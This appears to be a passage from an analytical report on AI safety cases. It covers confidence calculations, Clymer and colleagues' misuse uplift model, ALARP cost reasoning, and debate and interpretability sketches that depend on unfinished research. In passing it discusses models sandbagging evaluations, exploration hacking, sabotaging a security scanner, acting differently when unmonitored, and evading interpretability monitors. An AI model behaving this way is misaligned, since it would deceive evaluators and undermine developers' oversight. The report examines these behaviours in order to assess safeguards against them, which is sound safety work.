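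A strong claim is worth little if confidence in it is low. Suppose a developer claims that its system has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, which is the limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, and is 95% confident of this. Suppose also that if the developer is wrong, the chance is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is then roughly:

0.95 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.05 × 10⁻³ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵

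The total is 1 in 20,000, or 500 times the claimed limit, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is mistaken. To bring that part down to 10⁻⁷, the developer would need to be 99.99% confident in the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a technique for this, the "chain of confidence", in which assessors estimate how wrong they might be and then estimate how wrong that estimate might be.

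A developer can also trade the strength of a claim against confidence in it. Barrett and colleagues contrast the claim that a system poses no cyber risk with the claim that it has at most a stated probability of causing harm above a given number of dollars or deaths. The second claim is weaker but easier to be confident in. If nobody reports confidence, the first looks better. DeepMind's claim that its model "could not" cause severe harm is of the first kind.

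None of the four top-level claims compared in the previous section includes a level of confidence, and the only probability among them is Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit. Some sketches have places for numerical estimates, such as Balesni and colleagues' three probabilities and the error rate ε in the debate sketch. DeepMind's phrase "almost certainly incapable" expresses confidence only in words. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that the company gave no analysis of how much confidence its claims needed.

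Bloomfield and Rushby partly excuse the missing estimates. They write that random testing and red-teaming, the usual ways of evaluating AI, provide "very low confidence", and that the field lacks theories for calculating it.

### How doubts add up

Small doubts about individual claims can add up to a large doubt about the whole argument. Suppose a top-level claim holds if ten lower claims are all true, and the developer is 95% confident in each. If the ten claims are independent, the developer should be only about 60% confident that all of them are true.

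- If the ten claims are independent, confidence in the whole is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.
- If nothing is known about how they depend on each other, it is at least 1 − (10 × 0.05), or 50%.
- It can be at most 95%, because the whole can't be more certain than any one of its parts.

The 50% figure is called the Fréchet lower bound. Confidence falls that low only if no two claims are ever false together, so the ten 5% doubts add up to 50%. Confidence reaches 95% if all ten claims would be false in the same situations. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly list independence among the assumptions behind the lower bound. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) explain in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* that the bound also applies to correlated claims.

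A developer who reported 60% would have to defend the assumption that the ten claims are independent. That would be hard in an inability case, where the same evaluators test the same model with the same tools, and where one fact, such as the model underperforming on purpose, could make several claims false at once. In this example, though, assuming independence is cautious if failures share a cause, because overall confidence is higher when the doubts are concentrated in fewer situations. A developer who reported only 50% would have to defend the ten individual figures and show that the ten claims together are enough, but would not have to defend any assumption about dependence. A developer who reported close to 95% would have to show that nearly all the doubt has a single source.

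When two pieces of evidence each support the same claim, independence is instead the optimistic assumption. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of engineers who want to show that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing makes them 95% confident of this, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, makes them 90% confident. If the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%. If static analysis catches only problems that testing would also catch, confidence stays at 95%. Assuming independence would also be optimistic for DeepMind's two sets of tests, because deliberate underperformance could make both wrong together.

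### Barrett and colleagues' attempt

The fullest attempt to calculate confidence in one of the published arguments is by Barrett and colleagues, whose lead author later led the external review of DeepMind's case. They applied Assurance 2.0 to the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues and filled in some of the missing argument about novel attacks. Their fragment concerns a claim that the developer will detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. It rests on three subclaims:

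1. Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day.
2. The developer revises the safety case within five days of detection.
3. The developer takes the model offline within one day of the top-level safety claim becoming false.

For illustration, Barrett and colleagues assumed that the evidence gave 60%, 90% and 80% confidence in these subclaims. They also assigned confidence to four side-claims, such as that the three steps follow one another without delay. The three subclaim figures multiply to 43%, and including the side-claims lowers the result to 20%. Using the lower bound instead of multiplying gives a negative number, which they round up to zero.

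Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from a target of 95% confidence in this one fragment. The developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components, whichever method it used. They consider that "extremely difficult" to reach for any of the components, and a full safety case would be much larger. If it had 50 components and their confidence values were multiplied, each would need 99.9%.

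The starting figures are invented, so the 20% doesn't measure the risk from any real model. The 99.3% follows from having seven components that must all hold, not from those figures, and a developer can't avoid it by collecting better data on just one or two components.

*Estimates from a panel of language models.* To get confidence figures, Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and see a summary of the others' answers between rounds. As experts, they used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing 40 different roles such as economist or policy analyst. The process stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points.

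They first tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than Metaculus's human forecasters: its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened. They then asked it how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold, and repeated the whole procedure ten times.

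| Defeater | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% |
| Cyber risks outpace monitoring | 71% |
| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Combined scores miss real capabilities | 68% |
| Developers have incentives not to shut a model down | 67% |
| Evaluators under pressure choose biased tasks | 66% |
| The developer can't see how others enhance the model | 62% |
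| The model schemes and resists fine-tuning | 19% |

The panel rated only these defeaters. It did not produce the 60%, 90% and 80% in the worked fragment.

The standard deviation of each estimate across the ten runs was only 4 to 7 points, which Barrett and colleagues count in the method's favour. The method does give repeatable estimates, which human experts often don't. But 50 instances of one model share the same training and blind spots, so they can agree and all be wrong. The Metaculus test is also weak support for this use of the method. Its questions had definite answers, whereas "serious attacks may stay undisclosed" specifies no date, number or size of attack, so nobody could check whether 69% was right. Seven of the eight estimates lie within 11 points of one another, which suggests that the panel hardly distinguished between the statements it was judging.

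Taken at face value, the estimates are very bad for the template. The chance that none of the eight defeaters holds is at most 27%, because the most likely one has a 73% chance of holding. If the eight were independent, the chance that none holds would be about 1 in 3,700. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to remove or reduce most of these doubts before finishing a real case, so the figures describe a starting point.

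They conclude that numerical confidence is hard to establish, but that trying to establish it can improve a safety case. For example, a developer can use rough figures to decide which doubts to investigate first. They also warn that a more thorough case tends to get a lower confidence score, because each added claim adds some doubt. If a regulator required a minimum score, a developer could raise its score by leaving claims out.

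Even a reliable confidence figure can mislead if readers can't tell how much of it came from the evidence. Barrett and colleagues recommend comparing confidence before and after seeing the evidence. A developer who was 90% sure that a model was harmless before testing it, and 92% sure afterwards, has learned little from the tests, but reporting only the 92% could suggest otherwise.

### A revised way to calculate confidence

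By December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommended either multiplication or the lower bound for general use. Both methods always produce very low confidence in the top claim of a large argument, and they largely ignore how the argument works. Their new method uses different rules for different kinds of step. It multiplies doubts when diverse evidence supports the same claim, as in the software example above.

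When an argument deals with hazards one at a time, the new method averages the confidence in each part, weighted by that part's share of the risk. In the worked example, confidence is 90% for a hazard that accounts for 60% of the risk, 95% for a second that accounts for 30%, and 80% for everything else, which accounts for 10%. The weighted average is 90.5%.

The 90.5% average is better understood as the share of concerns, weighted by importance, that the argument has dealt with, not the probability that the top-level claim is true. If the third claim has only an 80% chance of being true, a top-level claim that needs all three can be at most 80% likely. A developer could apply this averaging rule to the cyber template, which divides attacks into conventional and novel ones, and get a high figure by giving novel attacks a small weight. The developer would have to defend that weight, though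 little is known about how much of the risk comes from attacks nobody has seen.

The new method doesn't help the seven-day claim. Bloomfield and Rushby use that fragment as their example of a "cumulative" case, a kind of step for which the old formulas are still appropriate. Detection, revision and shutdown must all happen, so strength in one can't make up for weakness in another.

### The misuse example: what is measured and what is assumed

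Clymer and colleagues took on the other judgement, how safe the system is. Their misuse example includes a formula for the harm that an AI assistant adds, which they call an uplift model. The risk in any scenario is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts at large-scale harm per year, and *D* is the expected damage from each success. p(t) is the chance that an attacker succeeds after spending time *t*, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The uplift is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

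The formula represents safeguards as a delay. If an attacker needs ten weeks to get around the safeguards for all the answers they require from the assistant, they reach any given chance of success ten weeks later than someone with an unprotected assistant.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 attempts a year, that each attacker gives up after 20 weeks, and that each success kills 100 people. An attacker's chance of success in 20 weeks is 0.1% with no assistant and 1% with an unprotected one. Expected deaths are then 10 a year with no assistant and 100 with an unprotected one, an increase of 90. Now suppose that safeguards use up half of the attacker's 20 weeks, and that ten weeks with an unprotected assistant gives a 0.3% chance of success. Expected deaths with the protected assistant are then 30 a year, 20 more than with no assistant.

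| Input | Source | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Threat experts | Assumed |
| Damage per success | Threat experts | Assumed |
| Time attackers will spend | Threat experts | Assumed |
| Chance of success with no assistant | Threat experts | Assumed |
| Chance of success with an unprotected assistant | Threat experts, using capability tests | Partly measured |
| Rate at which attackers make harmful requests | Threat experts, using capability tests | Partly measured |
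| Time needed to get round the safeguards | Red team | Measured, then adjusted and extrapolated |

The developer in the example is imaginary, so "measured" here describes what a real developer would do. Even the red team's times depend partly on judgement. A separate team works out how much time a banned user would lose before getting a new account, and experts then adjust that figure to allow for illegal methods the team can't try.

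The guesses about the number of attempts and the damage matter most, because they multiply everything else. If experts put both three times too low, the added harm is nine times higher than the developer thinks, however carefully the red team worked. But both guesses cancel out when the developer compares the assistant with and without safeguards. In the invented example, safeguards remove 78% of the added harm whether there are 100 attempts a year or 1,000. The model is therefore better suited to comparing safeguards than to supporting the safety case's claim that harm stays below an absolute threshold.

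Clymer and colleagues call this a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and list six assumptions behind it, "some of which are false". One is that the number of attempts per year is fixed, although more people might try if they had a capable assistant. Another is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attack takes. They say a developer can make every assumption conservative so that the model overstates the risk. The safety case's only evidence that the assumptions and estimates are conservative is "expert assessment". They acknowledge that too much caution could cause false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

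The formula for risk without an assistant also appears to contain a misprint, because it uses the chance of success *with* an unprotected assistant. Taken literally, it would mean that the protected assistant could never add risk.

Clymer and colleagues also used the model to simulate what would happen if someone published a method that defeated all the safeguards at once. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers need time to make progress. The hypothetical developer allows itself one month to respond, so it would have time to restrict access. With other settings it might not have enough time, but readers can see which settings matter and try different ones, which they couldn't do with a claim made only in words.

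Clymer and colleagues' model estimates safety without giving a level of confidence. They argue instead that the estimate is an upper bound on the risk, but a decision-maker would still want to know how likely the true risk is to exceed it.

### The case against numbers

Safety engineers were debating calculated confidence long before anyone applied it to frontier AI. In a NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) knew of little evidence that any proposed technique would give trustworthy results in practice. They examined 12 proposals, according to slides by Rushby (2017). Proposers had mostly presented an example in which the calculation gave a plausible answer, rather than testing their techniques with controlled experiments or historical studies. Barrett and colleagues report that Graydon and Holloway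 also found cases in which the calculations gave implausible answers. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods need further validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

Many practitioners share these doubts. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews in which 13 of 19 people who work on safety cases had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. Some interviewees doubted that anyone could reliably reduce the varied evidence for a claim to a single number.

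Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their new method is immune to Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. That answers the complaint about implausible results but not the one about testing, because a method can avoid every known absurd result and still give figures that are too high. A proper test would apply the method to many old safety cases and check whether about 95% of those that scored 95% turned out to be right, but frontier AI has almost no completed cases to check.

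Both verbal and numerical estimates of probability can mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that American officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion understood a "fair chance" of success in different ways, which contributed to the failure. They contrast this with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where engineers had serious worries about seals in cold weather but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty. Readers may likewise understand "almost certainly incapable" in different ways, while a calculated 99% would risk understating the uncertainty.

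The external reviewers of DeepMind's case, who included Barrett and Bloomfield, reported no point estimates in their main text, partly because more precise arithmetic would not settle the main disputes. Those were about whether the tests measure the right abilities and whether the results carry over to real use. The reviewers also did not try to assess confidence in the whole case, because such an assessment is most useful once an argument is sound and its defeaters have been dealt with. Bloomfield and Rushby insist on the same order, so a high confidence score can't compensate for a gap in the reasoning.

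The case against numerical estimates is stronger for confidence in a whole argument than for the risk itself. Readers can challenge each guess in a risk model like the one by Clymer and colleagues, but a single confidence score hides the guesses behind it. The reviewers ask only that developers assess their confidence in the top-level claim or, failing that, state which parts of the case they consider weakest. DeepMind could have identified the weakest parts without calculating anything, since it had already listed many of the doubts itself.

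## The absence of “as low as reasonably practicable” reasoning

British safety law requires operators that have met the limit on acceptable risk to keep reducing the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Without this requirement, a developer with such a limit and a trustworthy risk estimate could stop improving its safeguards as soon as the estimate fell below the limit. Feakins and colleagues propose applying ALARP to frontier AI, partly to deal with catastrophes whose severity seems to have no upper limit.

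### Gross disproportion

The rule comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment about a coal mine. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every travelling road, a tunnel that miners travel through. According to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary from the legal advice charity CASCAIDr, an owner who broke this duty could escape civil liability only by proving that avoiding the breach was not "reasonably practicable". In the judgment, Lord Justice Asquith wrote that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner has a defence only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

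In an ordinary cost-benefit test, a company adopts a safety measure if the benefits exceed the costs. Under ALARP, it must adopt the measure unless the costs are grossly larger than the benefits, and it has to show that they are. HSE interprets this as a bias towards safety that should grow with the risk. Its inspectors sometimes express the bias as a disproportion factor. A company can reject a measure only if

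cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

Neither the courts nor HSE have set a formula for the disproportion factor. HSE describes rules of thumb that go back to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* applies the method to a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 per year, and the plant will run for 25 years. Eliminating the risk is worth about £9,300, so with a factor of 10 the company might have to spend up to about £93,000 to do so.

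HSE also restricts what a company can count as a cost. Installation, maintenance and lost productivity count, but the company must subtract any savings. It can't argue that it is unable to afford the measure or that the measure would make a project unprofitable. Costs to other people, such as customers, don't count either.

### The three regions

In HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, ALARP is part of a wider framework that divides risks into three regions:

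- *Unacceptable.* HSE rules out the activity whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity.
- *Tolerable.* People put up with the risk for the sake of the benefits. They expect the operator to assess it properly, make it ALARP and review it periodically.
- *Broadly acceptable.* HSE regards the risk as insignificant and usually asks for nothing more, although the operator must still take any reasonably practicable precautions.

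The numerical limits discussed earlier separate these regions. An operator can cite cost to justify not reducing a tolerable risk, but according to the checklist, cost can't justify an intolerable one.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people, and a new control would halve that chance. Suppose also that preventing a death is worth £2 million, an illustrative figure. HSE's checklist uses £1,336,800, at 2003 prices.

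- Expected deaths without the control: 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 per year
- Expected deaths with the control: 1,000 × 1/2,000 = 0.5 per year
- Benefit of the control: 0.5 × £2 million = £1 million per year
- Highest cost that is not grossly disproportionate, with a factor of 10: £10 million per year

The developer must therefore adopt the control if it costs up to £10 million a year. Even at £12 million, it would have trouble justifying a refusal. HSE warns that the inputs to these calculations can be uncertain by a factor of three or more. Unless the developer had already used the most cautious inputs, it would need to show that the control costs more than about £30 million.

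Adding the control would leave the system in the example unacceptable, because it would still exceed HSE's limit of one accident with 50 or more deaths in 5,000 years. HSE wrote the limit for major industrial sites, so it applies to AI only by analogy, but a developer that accepted the analogy would have to find much stronger controls or not run the system.

The same calculation gives very different results for other risks. Each row below shows what a developer would have to spend to halve the risk.

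| Risk before the control | Expected deaths prevented per year | Benefit per year | Highest required cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths | 0.5 | £1 million | £10 million |
| 1 in 10 million chance of 1,000 deaths | 0.00005 | £100 | £1,000 |
| 1 in 20 million chance of 8 billion deaths | 200 | £400 million | £4 billion |

The second row is at the limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. ALARP adds almost nothing for a developer that has met a limit this strict if the event would kill 1,000 people. The third row is the earlier example of a system that meets the same limit but could kill everyone. ALARP makes up for that weakness in the limit because it would require the developer to spend up to £4 billion a year on halving the risk.

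### What a sketch would need to include

HSE can require an operator to demonstrate in its safety case that the risk is ALARP. Operators can often do so by showing that they follow established good practice. Frontier AI has little established good practice, and Feakins and colleagues point out that developers have no binding standards to derive safety requirements from. For new technologies, HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* advises companies to follow whatever good practice exists and then consider what more they could do, with the presumption that they will do it.

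A developer would therefore need to record the measures it decided against as well as those it adopted. For each rejected measure, it would estimate the cost and the effect on risk, and explain why the cost was grossly disproportionate to that effect. If several options were affordable, it would have to choose the one that left the least risk. HSE won't accept a less safe option just because it is much cheaper.

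None of the top-level claims in the sketches compared earlier takes this form. Each is a claim that the risk is low enough or that the model can't cause the harm. A developer could establish either claim without mentioning any safeguard it had considered and rejected.

DeepMind's inability argument leaves particularly little room for ALARP, because if a model cannot cause severe harm, no further control can reduce that risk. But DeepMind listed several doubts about its own argument, so some risk remains. In one route to harm that the external reviewers describe, a model weakens the company's security scanner while helping to maintain it. Requiring a security engineer to approve every change to the scanner might cost very little. Under ALARP, DeepMind would have to say whether it had considered such a measure and, if it had rejected it, why.

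In Barrett and colleagues' version of the cyber template, the developer detects a new type of attack and takes the model offline within seven days. A reviewer applying ALARP would want to know how much it would cost to do this in two days and how much damage the faster response would prevent. The precautions that Anthropic's sketches assume, such as reading transcripts of failed tests, could go in the list of adopted measures, but a reviewer couldn't judge from them what else the developer could have done.

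The misuse example by Clymer and colleagues comes closest to supplying what ALARP needs, because its formula estimates how much harm a safeguard prevents. In the invented figures used earlier, a protected assistant adds 20 deaths a year. If a further safeguard cut this to 15, the developer would have to adopt it under ALARP at any cost up to £100 million a year (5 deaths × £2 million × 10). But the example's safety argument is complete once expected harm is below the threshold T, so the developer need not consider the further safeguard.

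The £100 million figure is only as reliable as the guesses about attackers and damage. Those guesses don't affect comparisons between safeguards, so a developer could still use the formula to find which prevent the most harm per pound and adopt those first.

The York critics' own example is also incomplete. Feakins and colleagues consider a model whose training data contains information relevant to weapons, which the developer cannot remove entirely. They propose training the model on human feedback, then adding "deliberative alignment", which trains it to reason about safety rules before it answers. The risk owner may then accept that training on human feedback makes the model more sycophantic. They give no costs or probabilities, and don't explain why the developer should stop there. Under HSE's guidance, when a safety measure creates a risk from a different hazard, the operator has to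 make that risk ALARP too, so the developer would have to consider ways to reduce the sycophancy before accepting it.

Feakins and colleagues also mention that OpenAI and Apollo Research used deliberative alignment to reduce scheming from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that a developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. An ALARP argument would need an estimate of the cost of reducing it from 1% to 0.1%.

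### Cost and competitor clauses in developers' frameworks

Developers' safety frameworks give reasons for stopping short of the strongest safeguards, but these mostly concern competitors. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's October 2024 policy included a similar option, on the grounds that the company's own addition to the risk would be small. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its framework's measures might depend on other companies adopting similar ones. When it introduced the framework in 2024, DeepMind also warned that stronger measures could slow innovation and make AI capabilities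 less widely available. Later versions of these documents may differ.

These clauses only partly resemble ALARP. If a rival releases a model that gives anyone the same dangerous instructions, refusing to give them prevents fewer deaths, and the burden of refusing may become grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But under ALARP the developer would have to show this for each safeguard, and would still have to keep those that prevent some harm and take little effort or money.

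HSE would not accept the argument that a careful company must keep up because a careless one would otherwise take the lead. It discusses a railway operator whose higher fares might push passengers into cars, which are more dangerous. The operator need not consider this risk when working out what is reasonably practicable, because it doesn't control how people travel, and HSE leaves that question to the government. By the same reasoning, an AI company would consider the risks of its own system and leave the effects of competition to governments. The company also could not defend its safeguards by showing that everyone else's are equally weak, since HSE warns that even a universal practice in an industry may not be good practice.

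A company could count some of the revenue it loses by delaying a release as a cost of a safety measure. HSE distinguishes between lost production and deferred production, such as oil that stays in the ground while engineers repair a platform. For deferred production, the operator can count little more than the interest on the delayed revenue. A frontier model may be obsolete within a year, so much of the revenue from a delayed release would be lost rather than deferred.

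The developer could not count inconvenience to users as a cost, though it may be one of the biggest drawbacks of AI safeguards. For example, a filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses also hinders legitimate researchers. HSE considers effects on consumers when it writes regulations, but excludes them when a company argues that a measure is too expensive. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) calls for developers to discuss such trade-offs openly with the people affected, so that safety doesn't unjustifiably compromise values such as fairness and autonomy. That seems better suited to AI than HSE's narrow definition of cost, provided the developer isn't the only judge of what its users lose.

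### Catastrophes of unbounded severity

Feakins and colleagues write that ALARP makes it easier to deal with existential catastrophes of seemingly infinite severity, because a risk owner can choose to deploy a system once reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate.

If the severity really is infinite, ALARP makes the problem worse. Any reduction in the probability of the catastrophe then has an infinite benefit, so no finite cost is grossly disproportionate to it. The developer would have to adopt every measure that reduced the probability at all, including keeping the model switched off if that would reduce it. The developer would also have no way to choose between measures, because cutting the probability in half and cutting it by a millionth would have the same infinite benefit.

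A more charitable reading is that Feakins and colleagues want developers to use judgement instead of multiplying. They call for a "rigorous, context-specific risk assessment", and HSE accepts comparisons in words when the answer is fairly clear. A risk owner can see that a cheap control is worth having if it removes a major route to catastrophe, without deciding how bad extinction would be. But this approach works because it leaves out the infinite number. A large finite number, such as the eight billion deaths in the table, would also work, although that figure ignores the loss of future generations. HSE's value for a prevented death is based on what people would pay to reduce small risks to themselves, so it is a poor guide to the value of humanity's survival.

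Even if the severity were finite, the developer would first have to show that the risk is not in the unacceptable region. HSE believes that society finds some risks unacceptable because their consequences are too extreme, "however small the likelihood". If human extinction is one of these risks, the cost of further safeguards is irrelevant, and the activity could continue only for "exceptional reasons".

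Taken literally, that position would prohibit any activity that could conceivably end humanity, and nobody can prove that a chance is exactly zero. Somebody would therefore have to decide what chance is small enough to ignore or tolerate. Most of the sketches lack this criterion, and ALARP can't supply it. ALARP can help with catastrophic risks only after someone has set that limit and either given the harm a finite value or agreed to compare measures without one.

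### Other objections

ALARP is mainly a British rule. HSE describes "reasonably practicable" as at the heart of the British system and notes that some European directives set a different standard. Aviation's numerical limit for catastrophic failures doesn't depend on what it costs to meet. A safety case could therefore be rigorous without ALARP, and the sketches' lack of any rule for accepting risk is a more serious fault than their lack of ALARP.

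The rule's legal basis is also weaker than its influence suggests. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality* notes that the 1949 case was a personal injury claim, not a criminal prosecution, and came before the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. HSE has been reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but doesn't intend to change the principles behind the three regions.

Developers elsewhere can still use this reasoning, since any company can explain why it rejected a safeguard. Some may already have a related legal duty. The UK's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect members of the public who may be affected by their business, so far as is reasonably practicable. This duty may apply to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. It is much less certain that a court would extend it to harm caused by strangers who misuse a model.

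The lack of good data is a harder problem. Nobody knows the probability that a frontier model will cause a catastrophe, and few safeguards have a well-measured effect on it. If the inputs to the worked example were uncertain by a factor of 1,000, the developer could confidently reject the control only if it cost more than £10 billion a year, so ALARP would exclude almost nothing. Even the value of a prevented death is disputed. Thomas (2019), who recommends a rival method, writes that the British figure has "lost credibility".

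HSE says many decisions don't need precise figures. A very expensive measure with a marginal effect is probably unnecessary, and a cheap one with a large effect is probably required. This reasoning would settle many practical questions about AI, such as whether to log an agent's actions or limit its access to systems it doesn't need, but not whether to delay a major release by six months, where both the costs and the benefits could be enormous.

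The lack of enforcement is harder still to address. When an operator's safety case falls short, HSE can reject it, ask for a different option or stop the work. No regulator applies ALARP to frontier models in this way, so a developer that rejects a safeguard also decides whether its cost was grossly disproportionate. The developer could make that decision somewhat easier for outsiders to challenge by publishing the measures it rejected, with their estimated costs and effects. Other companies might then show that a measure costs far less than estimated, but they couldn't make the developer adopt it.

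## Evidence that depends on unfinished research

A developer can't judge whether a safeguard is worth using until it exists. Two of the published sketches rely on safeguards that are still being developed: debate training, and monitoring of a model's internal workings. Their authors acknowledge this. These two sketches are best understood as conditional arguments of the form "if researchers obtain result R, the system is safe".

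Someone can accept a conditional case without believing that the system is safe. Let S stand for "the system is safe". Then:

P(S) = P(S | R) × P(R) + P(S | not R) × P(not R)

A conditional safety case is an argument that a system is likely to be safe if some condition holds. If the condition is the use of a method that doesn't exist yet, no system a company wants to use today can meet it. The case doesn't cover systems that don't meet the condition, so it provides no assurance until someone develops the method, however good the rest of its reasoning is.

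A safety case sketch that depends on unfinished research can already be valuable as a research plan if the results it lists would be enough to complete the safety case and researchers could tell when they had obtained one. Mathematicians can check a proof that a debate protocol rewards correct answers. It is harder to check that human judges make few enough systematic errors, because someone first has to decide how many are acceptable. Buhl and colleagues raise this difficulty about their own debate sketch.

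### The debate sketch, premise by premise

Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI agent that does research in an offline datacentre. Developers send it a question, and it works for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour. It returns something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. The four claims in the argument concern training, errors at equilibrium, errors in use and the consequences of errors.

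The main obstacle to reaching an equilibrium in training is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that they can't be reinforced. For example, a debater might hide a good counterargument from people by never using it. The developers would see its performance level off and conclude that it was playing as well as it could. To rule this out, they need an "exploration guarantee", evidence that the model isn't passing up rewards. Buhl and colleagues list several ideas for getting one but don't know how to do it reliably, which they call "a major gap".

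Nobody can directly check the answers of a system that knows more than its judges, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with a hypothetical procedure, M, in which the debaters make every possible argument and counterargument and human judges rule on every branch. M has far too many branches to run in full, so a real debate follows only one. For errors to be rare at equilibrium, real debates have to give nearly the same answers as M, and M's answers have to be mostly true. M's answers could be wrong if the judges share a bias, or if a debater uses a word in different senses in different branches.

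*Errors in use.* The developers keep subjecting the agent's actions to debate after training, and retrain it on the results.

Sabotage is assumed to require at least Z bad actions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent takes 10,000 actions per run and an average of 0.1% are bad. That gives an average of ten bad actions per run, which is reassuring if Z is 50 but not if Z is five. A single run could also far exceed the average. If one run had 1,000 bad actions and 99 runs had none, the average would still be ten, so the developers would have to show that bad actions don't cluster in a few runs.

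In the table, a premise is "partly supported" if it had some evidence or a usable test in May 2025, and "missing" if it had neither.

| Premise | Support in May 2025 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters with realistic computing power can reach equilibrium | A proof that had not yet appeared | Missing |
| Training has levelled off | Ordinary measurements during training | Partly supported |
| Training can find the equilibrium in a realistic time | A result about much simpler games | Partly supported |
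| Exploration hacking is the main remaining danger | "Mostly a hunch" | Missing |
| The model is not exploration hacking | No reliable method | Missing |
| Debate gives nearly the same answers as M | A proof that had not yet appeared | Missing |
| M's structure favours true answers | Theoretical arguments, with known exceptions | Partly supported |
| Human judges make few systematic errors | A few experiments with mixed results | Partly supported |
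| A simulated judge accurately copies human judges | Suggestions for tests | Missing |
| Small errors don't change M's answer | None; the authors leave the evidence box blank | Missing |
| The error rate stays low during use | Continued training, if set up correctly | Partly supported |
| Sabotage takes at least Z bad actions | Reasons to expect it, but no full analysis | Partly supported |
| The agent takes fewer than Z bad actions | A simple calculation, once the error rate and Z are known | Partly supported |

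None of the premises in the debate-based safety case sketch was established. The most solid result behind it is a theorem that debate can settle a very large class of problems, but the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

### The interpretability sketch

The first of Anthropic's three sketches relies on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Grosse wants to show that the model can't sabotage the company or its oversight without setting off an internal alarm, and that it can't behave differently in tests without being caught. He invented all the results in the sketch, so each premise below is judged by what he could actually show.

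1. *The developer can find the features that matter.* It breaks the model's internal activity into features, has a weaker model label them, and selects those linked to deception or harmful plans. This is partly supported, since methods for learning and labelling features exist. But Grosse warns that the subtlest features might need a labelling model strong enough to be dangerous itself.
2. *No important feature is missing.* The developer estimates how many training examples it takes to plant a hidden behaviour (b) and how many times a feature must occur before the method learns it (r). If the developer learns features from a fraction f of the training data, the method sees about f × b of the relevant examples, so f must be at least r/b. With invented values of b = 1,000 and r = 200, the developer needs 20% of the data. If b is only 100, it needs twice as much data as there is. This premise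 is missing, and Grosse thinks the experiments might well not give usable numbers.
3. *The alarming features stay quiet in harmless use.* A single "high concern" feature ends the session. But a feature for "intent to carry out a harmful plan" would probably also activate when the model writes about Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. This premise is missing.
4. *Features keep their meaning.* If the model's internal representations change over a long conversation, it might plan something in a form the monitors no longer recognise. This is missing too.
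5. *The developer can make the model believe a statement.* It gives the model the same test twice, once labelled as a test and once as an unmonitored conversation with a real person. Each time, it adjusts features related to truth so that the model acts as if it believes the label. A higher score in the "unmonitored" version would suggest that the model hides its ability in tests. This premise is missing, and the adjustment might be so unnatural that the model notices or behaves oddly.
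6. *The whole procedure catches dangerous models.* One team builds models that secretly misbehave, and another team catches every one. This is missing. Even if the second team caught 20 out of 20, up to 14% of such models could still escape detection, by the same 95% bound used earlier for clean test records. Misalignment that arises naturally might also look quite different from anything the first team built.

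Researchers could test most of these premises on today's models, though the results might not hold for more capable ones. The missing-features problem is especially troublesome because the monitors would flag neither an honest model nor a dishonest one whose plans they couldn't detect.

### Writing sketches before the science is ready

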